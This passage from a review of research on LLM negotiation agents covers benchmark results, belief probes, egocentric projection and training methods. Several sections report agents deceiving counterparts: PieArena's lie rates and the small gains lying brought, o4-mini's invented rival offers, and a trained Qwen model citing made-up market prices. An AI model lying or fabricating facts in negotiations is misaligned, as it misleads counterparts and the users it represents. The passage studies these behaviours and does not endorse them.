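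The rigidity index is also easy to misread. GPT-4o-mini had the most rigid sellers, yet its typical deal was at the worst price a seller could accept. A seller who makes one sudden drop to the minimum and stays there would score as rigid. A typical negotiation has only five or six turns, and a curve with four adjustable numbers could fit many patterns that short, so small differences in the index mean little.

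Shah and colleagues then varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. The models mostly failed to use an advantage. When the prompts included details about the house and recent sales nearby, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six situations. o4-mini settled at $235,000 when the buyer was in a strong position and $226,300 when the seller was, the opposite of what one would expect. Including the background details raised GPT-4.1-mini's price from $225,000 to between $230,000 and $233,800.

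The prompts may explain some of this. In Shah and colleagues' printed examples, buyers have a target of $225,000, which is exactly the seller's minimum, and a limit of $235,000. A buyer that insisted on the target may just have been following instructions. But this doesn't explain why o4-mini did worse as a buyer when it had good alternatives.

People and models also used the strategies in different proportions. Active listening and empathetic questions made up 30% of the strategies people used but less than 5% of those used by each model. Setting an ambitious price and conceding gradually made up half of GPT-4.1-nano's strategies, compared with 18% of people's. Invented alternatives, such as a rival offer that doesn't exist, accounted for 7% of o4-mini's strategies and 3% of people's. However, the people negotiated by voice and the models in writing, so some of what was labeled active listening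 may have been the short responses people make in conversation.

Tests with larger models contradict Shah and colleagues' conclusion that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models. Their study used four small models from one developer, which is too narrow a sample to support such a general claim.

### Frontier agents and business students

For their PieArena benchmark, Zhu and colleagues compared agents with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In one scenario, students sold a property to OpenAI's GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. Across 68 completed negotiations, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the available value and the students 39.7%.

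In some of these negotiations, GPT-5 had a scaffold, which is software that guides the model. Before each message, the scaffold prompts the model to write private notes on the offers so far and the other side's apparent priorities, and then a plan for the next turn. GPT-5, with or without the scaffold, did significantly better than the students. The students always played the seller, though, so the result may partly reflect an advantage for buyers in this case.

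The second case was a job offer with seven issues. The students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, and the students and GPT-5 played each role equally often. In 40 completed negotiations, the students captured 53.8% of the value and GPT-5, with the scaffold, captured the rest. The difference wasn't significant, although a sample this small could miss a moderate advantage. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matches or outperforms trained business students.

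Zhu and colleagues also gave pairs of identical agents a separate job-offer exercise, in which pairs of students had created 87% of the maximum value on average. Agents running on GPT-5 (96%), Google's Gemini 3 Pro (95%) and xAI's Grok 4 (94%) did significantly better than the students. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse, but none did with the scaffold. These figures cover only completed deals, and the researchers had already excluded models that couldn't finish the exercise. An agent may also cooperate more easily with a copy of itself than with a different agent.

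The ranking of the models is based on negotiations between them. Each model's skill is estimated from the difference between the two sides' shares, allowing for who spoke first and which role each model played. GPT-5 came first overall. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the cases with several issues but 11th of 13 when only the price was at stake, so the overall ranking hides a large difference in what the models are good at.

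### Similar scores, different conduct

PieArena also measures how the agents behaved. These measures serve the same purpose as a profile, though they aren't strategy labels. The table shows some of the results for models without the scaffold, pooled across three cases.

| Model | Share of value | Lie rate | Reputation (0 to 1) | Correct calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 23% | 0.64 | 99.6% |
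| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55% | 18% | 0.61 | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 40% | 0.64 | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 34% | 0.64 | 100% |
| Grok 3 | 50% | 16% | 0.59 | 15% |

Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro achieved almost the same results, although one lied more than twice as often as the other. Grok 3 got as large a share as GPT-5.2 but made far more mistakes when calculating the value of a deal.

Lying was only weakly related to getting a better deal. Based on 3,270 deals with several issues, an agent that always lied would be expected to gain about 3 percentage points of the value against an opponent that never lied. Agents with better reputations tended to get smaller shares, perhaps because pushing for more makes a worse impression.

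### Resemblance and skill

How closely a model matches the human average doesn't show how well it negotiates. The average includes poor negotiators as well as good ones, and in the campsite data some common habits, such as appeals to fairness, were correlated with lower scores. The average may also not represent any actual player. If half of all players joke constantly and the other half never do, a model that jokes occasionally will match the average without resembling either group.

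Agents can also succeed in ways that would be unusual for people. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480 for a camera, dropped to $475 and then $450, and returned to $480 to close the deal. Human buyers normally raise their offers as they go. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), notes that such moves sometimes got a model a lower price but would probably stall a negotiation with a person. That paper leaves open whether developers should train models to bargain more like people or build on the models' own strengths.

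Whether an agent should negotiate like a person depends on what it is for. A program that helps students practise negotiation should behave like a plausible human opponent and make some of the mistakes people usually make. Someone who sends an agent to buy a camera from another agent probably cares about the price and whether the agent lied to get it. Human style matters more when the seller is a person, who may refuse to continue after a buyer lowers an offer.

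"Human-aligned" can also mean that a score reflects people's preferences. Oh and colleagues use the term this way for the score in AgoraBench, their benchmark covering nine kinds of market. They showed people pairs of negotiations, asked which was better, and fitted the score to the answers. It combines how much the buyer saved, how far the price fell from the seller's first offer, and how closely the goods matched what the buyer wanted. The score predicted people's choices better than profit alone did, but it doesn't measure tactics, so an agent could do very well on it while negotiating unlike any human buyer.

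### How stable a profile is

A profile is more useful if the agent behaves similarly in other negotiations. PieArena's lie rates suggest that some agents do and others don't:

| Model | Price only | Price only, with scaffold | Several issues | Several issues, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 47% | 21% | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 14% | 48% | 45% |
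| Grok 3 Mini | 12% | 11% | 3% | 2% |

Without the scaffold, o4-mini had the second-highest lie rate of the 13 models when bargaining over a price and the second-lowest when bargaining over several issues. The scaffold more than halved GPT-5's rate in price bargaining and raised it by nearly half in bargaining over several issues. Averaged over all the cases, the rate rose only from 23% to 24%. Grok 3 Mini was more consistent, with the lowest rate of any model in all four conditions.

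Instructions can change an agent's style more directly. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) gave models seven personas, including cooperative, selfish and cunning. The desperate persona's instructions were to exaggerate its neediness and "beg and plead" for a better price. A profile of such an agent would mostly describe the prompt. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* separates three sources of variation: the person who delegates the negotiation, the prompt, and the company that provides the model. Testing each model with a single prompt can't show how much of its profile depends on the wording.

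A model's profile also depends on its role and its opponent. In the house-price study, GPT-4o-mini had a rigidity of 0.22 as a buyer and 0.74 as a seller, a much larger difference than people showed. Both sides were copies of the same model, so each copy's behaviour also depended on how the other responded. If two copies keep thanking each other, the model will look very polite in its profile, but it might thank a curt opponent much less.

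Researchers could check this by testing an agent against the same opponents under several prompts and in both roles. The simulated counterparts of Zhang and colleagues would suit this test because they follow fixed rules. Some give accurate hints about their position, others give none, and one group bargains aggressively to see whether an agent gives in too easily. The variation within one agent could serve as a baseline, like the variation between people in the jersey dispute. If changing the prompt alters an agent's profile as much as replacing the model does, the profile describes that set-up and shouldn't be attributed to the model.

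## Whether an agent's picture of its counterpart is right

The elicit-preference label covers only the question, so two AI agents could ask the same thing and get the same label but form different partner models (pictures of the counterpart's preferences and limits). To find out which agent is right, a researcher has to know what the counterpart really wants and what each agent believes about the counterpart.

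Knowing the counterpart's real preferences is easy in an experiment, because the researcher can assign them and hide them from the agent. Finding out what the agent believes about them is harder. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, the agent records its belief about the counterpart before each decision. Cosentino and colleagues searched the agents' written reasoning for remarks about what the partner valued, and compared these with the partner's five most important concerns. Agents with no information beyond the conversation did better than chance. Searching the reasoning avoids interrupting the agent with questions, but it can only score beliefs the agent happens to write down.

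### Negotiations with known answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, generated 40 scenarios about job offers and supplier contracts. Each has five issues, and the parties can settle each issue at one of five levels. Both sides have a private table of points, with weights that add up to 100. The mix of issues is always the same, as in this invented job offer:

| Issue | Employer's weight | Candidate's weight | Type |
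|---|---|---|---|
| Contract length | 40 | 12 | Suitable for trading |
| Remote work | 10 | 38 | Suitable for trading |
| Salary | 25 | 25 | Opposed, with equal weight |
| Start date | 20 | 18 | Both want the same date |
| Parking | 5 | 7 | Minor |

The employer should get its way on contract length and the candidate on remote work. Both want the same start date, so they only have to notice that they agree. If points rise evenly from the worst date to the best, settling on the midpoint loses them a combined 19 points and benefits neither.

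Five issues with five levels each allow 3,125 deals. Li, Chen and colleagues had a program score every deal, so they knew which were Pareto-optimal and how much joint value was available. Neither side would accept less than 30% of its own maximum.

Agents running on two different models played each scenario four times. The models swapped roles, and the instructions either told the agents to describe their priorities truthfully or allowed them to mislead. On each turn, an agent wrote a message, proposed a complete deal and said whether it accepted the other side's last proposal.

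The agents reached a deal in 154 of the 160 negotiations (96.2%), usually within about six turns. Only one of those deals (0.7%) was Pareto-optimal. Pareto optimality is a strict test with so many possible deals, since even a near miss fails it. But the average deal also lost 20.5% of the available joint value, and 76.6% of deals missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Permission to mislead made no clear difference to the value lost.

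Li, Chen and colleagues compared these results with the average of all the deals that both sides would have accepted. This is what the parties could expect if they picked an acceptable deal at random:

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best outcome on the shared issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents lost a little less value than random choice would have, and the difference is statistically reliable. They did no better than chance on the other two measures. Thompson and Hastie found that people similarly overlook shared interests.

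### Questions about a frozen transcript

Li, Chen and colleagues tested what an agent could have learned about its partner. They froze each transcript so that nothing they did later could change the evidence, then gave a model the transcript and one side's private payoffs. They asked the model to rank the partner's priorities, identify any issue on which the two sides agreed, and estimate the partner's reservation value. Each such set of questions is a probe. Each round had 320 probes, one for each side of 160 negotiations, and there were nine rounds under different conditions, for a total of 2,880 probes.

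In the basic condition, the model identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five issues. Its rankings put about three-quarters of pairs of issues in the right order, compared with half for guessing. Its success rate at recognising the issue on which the sides agreed was only 36.9%. The model's confidence averaged 0.537 when it was right about the top priority and 0.520 when it was wrong, too small a difference for an agent to use in deciding when to ask another question.

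The model's estimates of its partner's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Both sides' reservation values were apparently always 30 points, so the model would have been exactly right to assume that its partner's matched its own. It typically guessed about 53 instead, which would make many acceptable deals look impossible.

One model answered all the probes, including those about negotiations that a different model had conducted. The answers therefore show what the answering model could infer from a transcript, which may differ from what the negotiating agent believed at the time. The answering model did about as well when the prompt described it as an uninvolved analyst (53.8%) as when described as the negotiator, which is less surprising given that it had the same transcript in both cases and no other memory of the negotiation.

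### Egocentric projection

In the remaining conditions, Li, Chen and colleagues changed one thing at a time and left the rest of the evidence alone. The results for the partner's top priority were:

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Negotiator's role and payoffs | 51.2% |
| Analyst's role, same payoffs | 53.8% |
| Analyst's role, payoffs matching the partner's | 66.6% |
| Analyst's role, payoffs opposed to the partner's | 51.6% |
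| Partner's messages in an assertive tone | 52.5% |
| Partner's messages in an accommodating tone | 47.2% |
| A note that the partner is senior | 52.8% |
| A note that the partner is junior | 52.8% |

The most important comparison is between matching and opposed payoffs. Suppose the partner is the candidate in the invented job offer, who cares most about remote work. The analyst's private payoff table also puts remote work first in the matching condition, but puts other issues first in the opposed condition. The candidate's words and offers are identical in both conditions, so a model that relied only on this evidence would give the same answer in both. But the model was right 15 percentage points more often when its own payoffs matched the partner's.

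Psychologists call this egocentric projection, which means attributing one's own preferences to someone else. When the payoffs match, a model that projects gets the right answer without inferring anything from the conversation. The experiment uses an analyst because changing a negotiator's payoffs would make that negotiator's earlier offers look strange, and the model might react to the inconsistency.

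The 15 points are a difference in accuracy, so at least 15% of the answers changed. The share could be higher, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy. Nearly all of the difference came from the matching condition. Opposed payoffs lowered accuracy only slightly compared with the ordinary ones, probably because the two sides in the original scenarios never had the same top priority, so projection already didn't help.

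In these negotiations, the partner had proposed a complete deal on every turn, which is much better evidence of what it wanted than the agent's own preferences. Projecting one's own preferences onto a stranger can be reasonable when nothing else is known about them, since they may want what most people want. But projection leads to the same error as the fixed-pie bias, because an agent that thinks its partner shares its priorities will see nothing to trade.

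Projection can also make a benchmark score misleading. About one in six pairs of campers have identical rankings, and an agent that just projected its own ranking onto its counterpart would be exactly right about all of them. Li, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar preferences and pairs with opposed ones.

Tone had a smaller effect than the model's own payoffs. When the partner's messages were rewritten in different tones, with the same offers and numbers, the assertive versions led to slightly better answers, perhaps because they made the partner's priorities clearer. Describing the partner as senior or junior didn't affect accuracy on the top priority, but the senior description raised the estimated reservation value by about one point.

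In the last condition, the model had to say what its partner believed the model's own top priority was. Its answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they understand the preferences behind it. But because one model answered for both sides, it may have made the same mistake twice. Using different models for the two sides would be a better test. The model also expected the partner to know its top priority in 68.8% of cases, so it overestimated how clearly it had conveyed that priority. In experiments that de Weerd describes, people spontaneously reasoned about what a trading partner thought of them when the partner could do the same.

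Li, Chen and colleagues don't name the models they used, so it is unclear how their results apply to current systems. The best agents in PieArena created about 95% of the available value in a job-offer exercise, which suggests that some models are much better at finding trades than the ones Li, Chen and colleagues used. But the two exercises differ in difficulty and scoring, and PieArena didn't test its agents' beliefs.

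### A counterpart that follows rules

If both sides are LLMs, an agent may do badly because it misjudged its counterpart or because the counterpart was unusually stubborn. TERMS-Bench, the price-bargaining benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by using a program as the counterpart. Each counterpart has three hidden traits: a reservation value, a level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. When it makes a new offer, it moves part of the way from its last price to its reservation value:

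new price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation value) + random noise

If a seller's last price was $80, its reservation value is $50 and λ is 0.2, its next price will be about $74. Urgent and conciliatory counterparts have a higher λ, so they concede faster. Large concessions by the agent lower λ, so the counterpart concedes more slowly. An LLM then puts the offer into words but cannot change the price.

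Every agent faces the same 1,800 cases, each lasting up to ten rounds, and can state its beliefs about the three traits as it bargains. Zhang and colleagues report detailed belief scores for ten of the 13 models they tested. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, which did much worse, these models' estimates of the reservation value were off by 11% to 13% of the allowed price range. That range was $100, so the estimates were off by $11 to $13, about half the width of the typical zone of possible agreement, which was about $25.

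The models were also poor at recognising the counterpart's stance. The stance they rated most likely was correct 39% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three. Zhang and colleagues also scored the probabilities the models gave each stance, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). The ten models scored between 0.324 and 0.364, about the same as the 0.333 they would have scored by always giving each stance a probability of one-third, and only three did better than that.

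The stronger models' beliefs didn't improve as the negotiation went on, and some became less accurate. Part of the reason may be that easy negotiations end early, leaving only harder ones in the later rounds. The models may also lack a reliable way to combine new evidence with old. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) adds a Bayesian method, which keeps a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises it as evidence comes in. Its estimates were more accurate than those from asking an LLM directly or from using only the numerical offers. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues test whether LLMs can work out an opponent's preferences from the history of offers.

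Zhang and colleagues compared counterparts that followed the same pricing rules but differed in whether their messages hinted at their stance. The hints were accurate, yet all 13 agents captured 1 to 7 percentage points less of the zone when they received them. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and pressure made them erratic. The penalty was smaller when the agents bargained over real Amazon products and could see their usual prices, probably because this gave them something to rely on besides the counterpart's tone.

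### Finding the cause of a poor result

Because the counterpart's rules are known, Zhang and colleagues could also calculate what an agent should believe after each round. They compared four conditions:

1. The agent forms its own beliefs from the conversation.
2. The agent receives a summary of the best possible estimate of the counterpart's traits.
3. The agent receives the true traits.
4. A program that knows the counterpart's rules calculates the best move.

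The improvement from each condition to the next is a share of the total gap between the agent and the program. The first share is attributed to inference, the second to uncertainty that even a perfect reader would have, and the third to control, or choosing good moves once the traits are known. The table shows approximate shares for four models. Missing figures were calculated from the others, since each row adds up to 100%.

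| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from learning its counterpart's true traits, so its main problem was choosing moves. Claude Opus 4.7 gained a great deal from the true traits but almost nothing from the best possible estimate of them. This small inference share doesn't mean that its own beliefs were accurate, because the model may have been unable to use a list of probabilities, or the estimate may have been too uncertain to change its offers.

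Once Claude Opus 4.7 knew the traits, it did better than the program, so its control share is negative. The program has to infer the traits from the conversation and chooses from a limited set of prices. This gives a model that already knows the traits an advantage, so the control figures probably understate how often models choose poor moves.

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the 13 models were leading or nearly leading systems in spring 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By June, the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, listed the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 5 Fable. The belief scores therefore describe models from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

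### What the tests gain and lose

Researchers could combine strategy labels with belief tests by labeling an agent's questions and checking whether its estimate of the counterpart's priorities improves after each answer. This would distinguish an agent that asks useful questions from one that asks because its prompt recommends it. It could also show whether an agent learns more from offers than from questions, which labels alone cannot show.

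Fixed preferences make this possible but also make the task less natural. Real negotiators may not know exactly how much they value a start date, and a good argument may change their minds. The campsite players at least wrote their own reasons for wanting the supplies. In these newer tests, an agent has a table of numbers, and nothing said in the negotiation changes its counterpart's table.

With frozen transcripts, as with NegotiationToM, the reader cannot influence what the other side reveals. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) makes a similar point about driving. At a junction, another driver may look determined to go first until you approach, and only then slow down. A model that reads a record of the encounter never has to decide whether to edge forward and find out. Kumar's benchmark therefore has models drive in a simulation and scores their actions against the other road user's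 hidden intention. Scoring actions also avoids relying on a model's description of its beliefs, which may not match what guides its moves. The best model succeeded in 68% of cases on average.

Neither *Mind or Message?* nor TERMS-Bench includes human counterparts. A person might respond to a generous concession with one of their own, while the program's rules make it concede less. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with people and studies of bargaining over several issues are important next steps.

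Rapport also has little value in either test, because the payoffs depend only on the terms of the deal. In one version of TERMS-Bench, agents negotiate 50 times in a row with a fixed group of suppliers, carrying over their cash and their beliefs about each supplier. But the suppliers apparently follow the same rules regardless of how an agent treated them before, so the agent gains nothing from building goodwill.

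## Whether agents turn knowledge of the counterpart into better deals

An agent that knows what its counterpart wants still has to decide what to offer. Suppose two campers have opposite rankings. The first values each package of water at 5 points, food at 4 and firewood at 3, and the second values them at 3, 4 and 5. The proposed deal gives the first camper two water, one food and one firewood, worth 17 points, and leaves the second with 21. Then the first camper realises how much the second wants firewood. Giving up the firewood as a friendly gesture would leave the first camper with 14 points and the second with 26. Trading it for the second camper's only package of water would leave them with 19 and 23.

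Both moves are based on the same correct partner model and raise the joint total, but only the exchange benefits the camper who worked out what the neighbour wanted. Researchers test whether agents use knowledge of their counterpart by giving it to some agents, withholding it from others and comparing the deals.

### Informing one side

Cosentino and colleagues made this comparison using a car purchase. The buyer and seller both ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and negotiated ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each agent had its own random, private weights for these terms. The researchers scaled each agent's result so that 0 is its walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

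In some conditions, one or both agents also received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice on how to exploit it, including never to give away something the other side values for free. There were 100 negotiations in each condition:

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
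| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so the evidence that the list failed to help the seller is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016.

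This result is strange because a lone decision-maker can't do worse by learning more, since it can always ignore what it learned. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) traces this point to Blackwell (1953). In a negotiation, knowing more can hurt you if the other side reacts to what you know. But here the buyer's prompt was the same whether or not the seller had the list, so the seller could have ignored the list.

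The averages seem to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as 0 for both sides, informing the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's almost unchanged. However, the failure rates are uncertain because there were so few negotiations. In a second run without lists, only 5% failed instead of 13%.

The informed agents paid attention to their lists and usually described the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but the sellers didn't charge more in return for concessions. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't.

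The prompts may be partly responsible, because they told both agents that making a deal was important and to seriously consider reasonable offers. A seller with those instructions might treat the list as a guide to pleasing the buyer. But the Qwen buyers had the same instructions and tended to hold back on what the seller wanted, so the role mattered too. DeepSeek-R1's buyers were more accommodating.

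### Measuring concessions and gains in one offer

To see where the sellers went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers for each new offer. The first, concession toward the counterpart, measures how far the offer moves in the direction the agent thinks the other side wants:

concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms mentioned in the agent's reasoning about its counterpart

Here Δ is the change in a term since the agent's last offer, as a share of that term's range, and d is +1 if the agent thinks the counterpart wants more of it and −1 if less. The second number, own gain, measures how far the same offer moves towards what the agent itself wants on its K most important terms:

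own gain = (s₁Δ₁ + s₂Δ₂ + … + s_KΔ_K) ÷ K

where s is +1 if the agent wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

Take an invented seller whose three main priorities are a high price, a low trade-in allowance and late delivery. It believes that the buyer wants a lower down payment and a lower price. Its down payment can range from 15% to 40% and its price from $25,000 to $55,000. It could make either of these offers:

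| | Down payment | Price | Concession | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 35% to 25% | $37,000 to $40,000 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.03 |
| Giveaway | 35% to 25% | $37,000 to $34,000 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | −0.1 ÷ 3 = −0.03 |

Cutting the down payment by 10 percentage points is two-fifths of its range, so it adds 0.4 to the concession in both offers. Changing the price by $3,000 is a tenth of its range. In the first offer, the price change goes against the buyer and adds nothing to the concession, but gives the seller a small gain.

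In the experiment, an agent's own gain was typically near zero or negative when it made a concession. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return.

This measure penalizes ordinary bargaining, though. An agent that opens by asking for everything it wants can only make concessions after that, and the benefit appears in the counterpart's next offer, which own gain leaves out. A skilled negotiator could therefore have a negative own gain on every turn. The difference between informed and uninformed agents is better evidence, because the same problem affects both. The measures also don't account for how much each term is worth. A tenth of the price range counts the same as a tenth of the delivery range, even if the seller cares far more about the price.

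### Opening prices and compulsory trades

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price was strongly related to the first price anyone mentioned, but only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. In an efficient deal, the side that cares more about price would get the better price. The researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, so the correlation can't prove that they caused the final prices. But it is consistent with agents adjusting the numbers already proposed instead of looking for trades.

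To test whether a reminder to ask for something in return would help, Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to complete a plan before each offer. The plan named a term to concede, a term to demand in return and the resulting package. When both sides had lists, the average distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal deal was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. The lists did help, since the distance was 0.084 with neither lists nor plans.

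In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment and asked for a $7,000 trade-in allowance in return. The seller added the accessories package but put the allowance back to $5,000. Both plans were sensible, each pairing a concession with a demand, but the seller's demand reversed the buyer's.

The campsite scheme's written definition of coordination includes offering a trade, so both offers fit it. An annotator would probably find more coordination in the negotiations with compulsory plans, although the deals were no better. Labels also can't separate the trade from the giveaway in the car example, because a seller could introduce either with "I can lower the down payment so that this works for both of us." A researcher with the private payoffs could separate them by calculating how many points each offer in a labelled message would add or remove for each side.

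### Training a small model to negotiate

An agent may be able to learn through practice to use its knowledge of the counterpart. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes SocialRL, a training method that Microsoft researchers applied in 2026 to Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. After each of many negotiations, the model received a reward based on the quality of the deal for its own side. Training made it more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards. The researchers trained a separate copy on each of six tasks: Deal or No Deal, the campsite task, Craigslist haggling, a job offer, scheduling a meeting and buying from an online marketplace. For the two price tasks, the model first learned to imitate example negotiations.

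| Task | Untrained | Trained on the task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| Campsite (CaSiNo) | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job offer | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Meeting | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

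The trained copies did about as well as GPT-5.2 on average, but GPT-5.5 beat them on every task except the job offer. A single model trained on all six tasks in turn averaged 0.627.

The gain on the campsite task was small. The task's score follows a curve rather than rising in proportion to the points a player wins out of 36. The curve is centred on the best result a player could get from a deal that is Pareto-optimal and leaves neither camper preferring the other's share. Near the centre, one extra point raises the score by about 0.04, so training added less than one point per negotiation. The untrained model's score differed by 0.02 between two of the study's evaluations.

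Training changed how the model responded to resistance. In one campsite negotiation, the untrained model asked for all three packages of food and, after one refusal, dropped to one. The trained model was more likely to set a minimum, such as two packages of food, and give up items that were worth less to it. The share of campsite games in which it conceded too much fell from 17.3% to 13.6%.

The share of its messages with polite language also rose, from 16% to 59%, so a researcher who judged the agent by its tone might conclude that it had become more accommodating. On Craigslist, the model learned to cite market prices during the imitation stage, and the share of its messages that did so rose from 4% to 30%. The task provided no market prices, so the model had made some of them up.

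### Predicting what the counterpart will do

The SocialRL researchers also tested which kind of understanding goes with better deals. They divided each turn into three steps: infer the counterpart's preferences, choose an action and predict the reply. Telling the untrained model to follow these steps lowered its average score on four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353. The researchers then trained copies of the model to imitate GPT-5.2. Copies trained only on its actions averaged 0.500, and copies that also learned its inferences and predictions averaged 0.546.

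Among the trained versions, those that predicted the counterpart's next action more accurately got better deals. How accurately they inferred the counterpart's preferences had little relationship with their results. This makes sense, because knowing that a neighbour wants firewood doesn't tell you whether they will give up two packages of water to get it.

However, training raised accuracy on the next action by about 30 percentage points, from 54%, and accuracy on preferences by about 9 points at most. A skill that varies so little between versions is unlikely to correlate strongly with their results, even if it is essential. The causation might also run the other way, since reasonable offers may draw replies that are easier to predict.

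An agent that can predict replies can test an offer before making it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, built such an agent for repeated negotiations with the same opponent. On each turn, it works as follows:

1. A second LLM reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part.
2. The agent thinks of five different strategies and writes a possible message for each.
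3. For each message, the agent and the simulated opponent play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the message that led to its highest simulated payoff.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in price bargaining and in a game of exchanging resources. With Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, it raised the agent's average payoff in all 12 combinations of model, game and role or starting order, and it beat the alternatives in 11. Asking the model to imagine the whole simulation in a single response usually worked less well, and turning on step-by-step thinking alone lowered the payoff in four of eight comparisons.

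Part of the benefit came from having several messages to choose from. As a seller, Qwen3 gained nearly as much when another model picked the best message without simulating the opponent. But Llama, as a buyer, improved substantially only with the simulation. Liu and colleagues also found that the simulated opponent became more accurate as the history grew, so the method may help less in a first meeting.

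Agents don't seem to make these adjustments reliably on their own. When Liu and colleagues had copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash play each other in 20 consecutive price negotiations, most improved little between the first five and the last five, even though they could read the full history. *Hierarchical Agenda Reasoning for Strategic Multi-Turn Dialogue Agents* reports a similar weakness within single negotiations. Its benchmark, StrategicBench, has 30 tasks inspired by teaching materials from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models, but they failed to revise their strategy in response to the opponent. Agents reached more and better agreements when their goals stayed fixed and they chose their tactics separately, which let them drop a failed tactic without giving up the goal.

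### Knowing the other side's price limit

Some of the best evidence that agents can use knowledge of their counterpart comes from price bargaining. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two Gemini 1.0 Ultra agents negotiate over one item. The seller's cost was $1,000, the buyer's limit varied, and the seller made the first offer. Both agents had instructions to close the deal quickly. When both knew the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, the seller took about 78% of the difference between them, averaged over cases where the buyer's limit was at least $2,000. When the buyer knew the seller's cost but the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, they split the difference about equally.

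Deng and colleagues conclude that the buyer exploited its information advantage. But the buyer knew the seller's cost in both conditions, while the seller no longer knew the buyer's limit in the second, so the result may instead show how well the seller had been using that knowledge. Either way, at least one agent used information about its counterpart to get a better price.

This is consistent with the car experiment. A seller who learns that a buyer will pay up to $2,000 knows to push the price up and where to stop, but one who learns that the buyer cares about the interior and delivery date still has to work out what to ask for in return. Models differ even when only the price is at stake, as Zhang and colleagues found when they revealed the counterpart's true traits.

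An agent can also get a good price with little modelling of its counterpart. Zhang and colleagues included a simple rule that, with each offer, moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its own limit. The rule uses no information about the counterpart, but it captured 39% of the zone of possible agreement, compared with 19% for GPT-4o-mini. The other 12 models all captured more than half. In a study that tests only weak agents, an agent that just concedes slowly might therefore appear to understand its counterpart.

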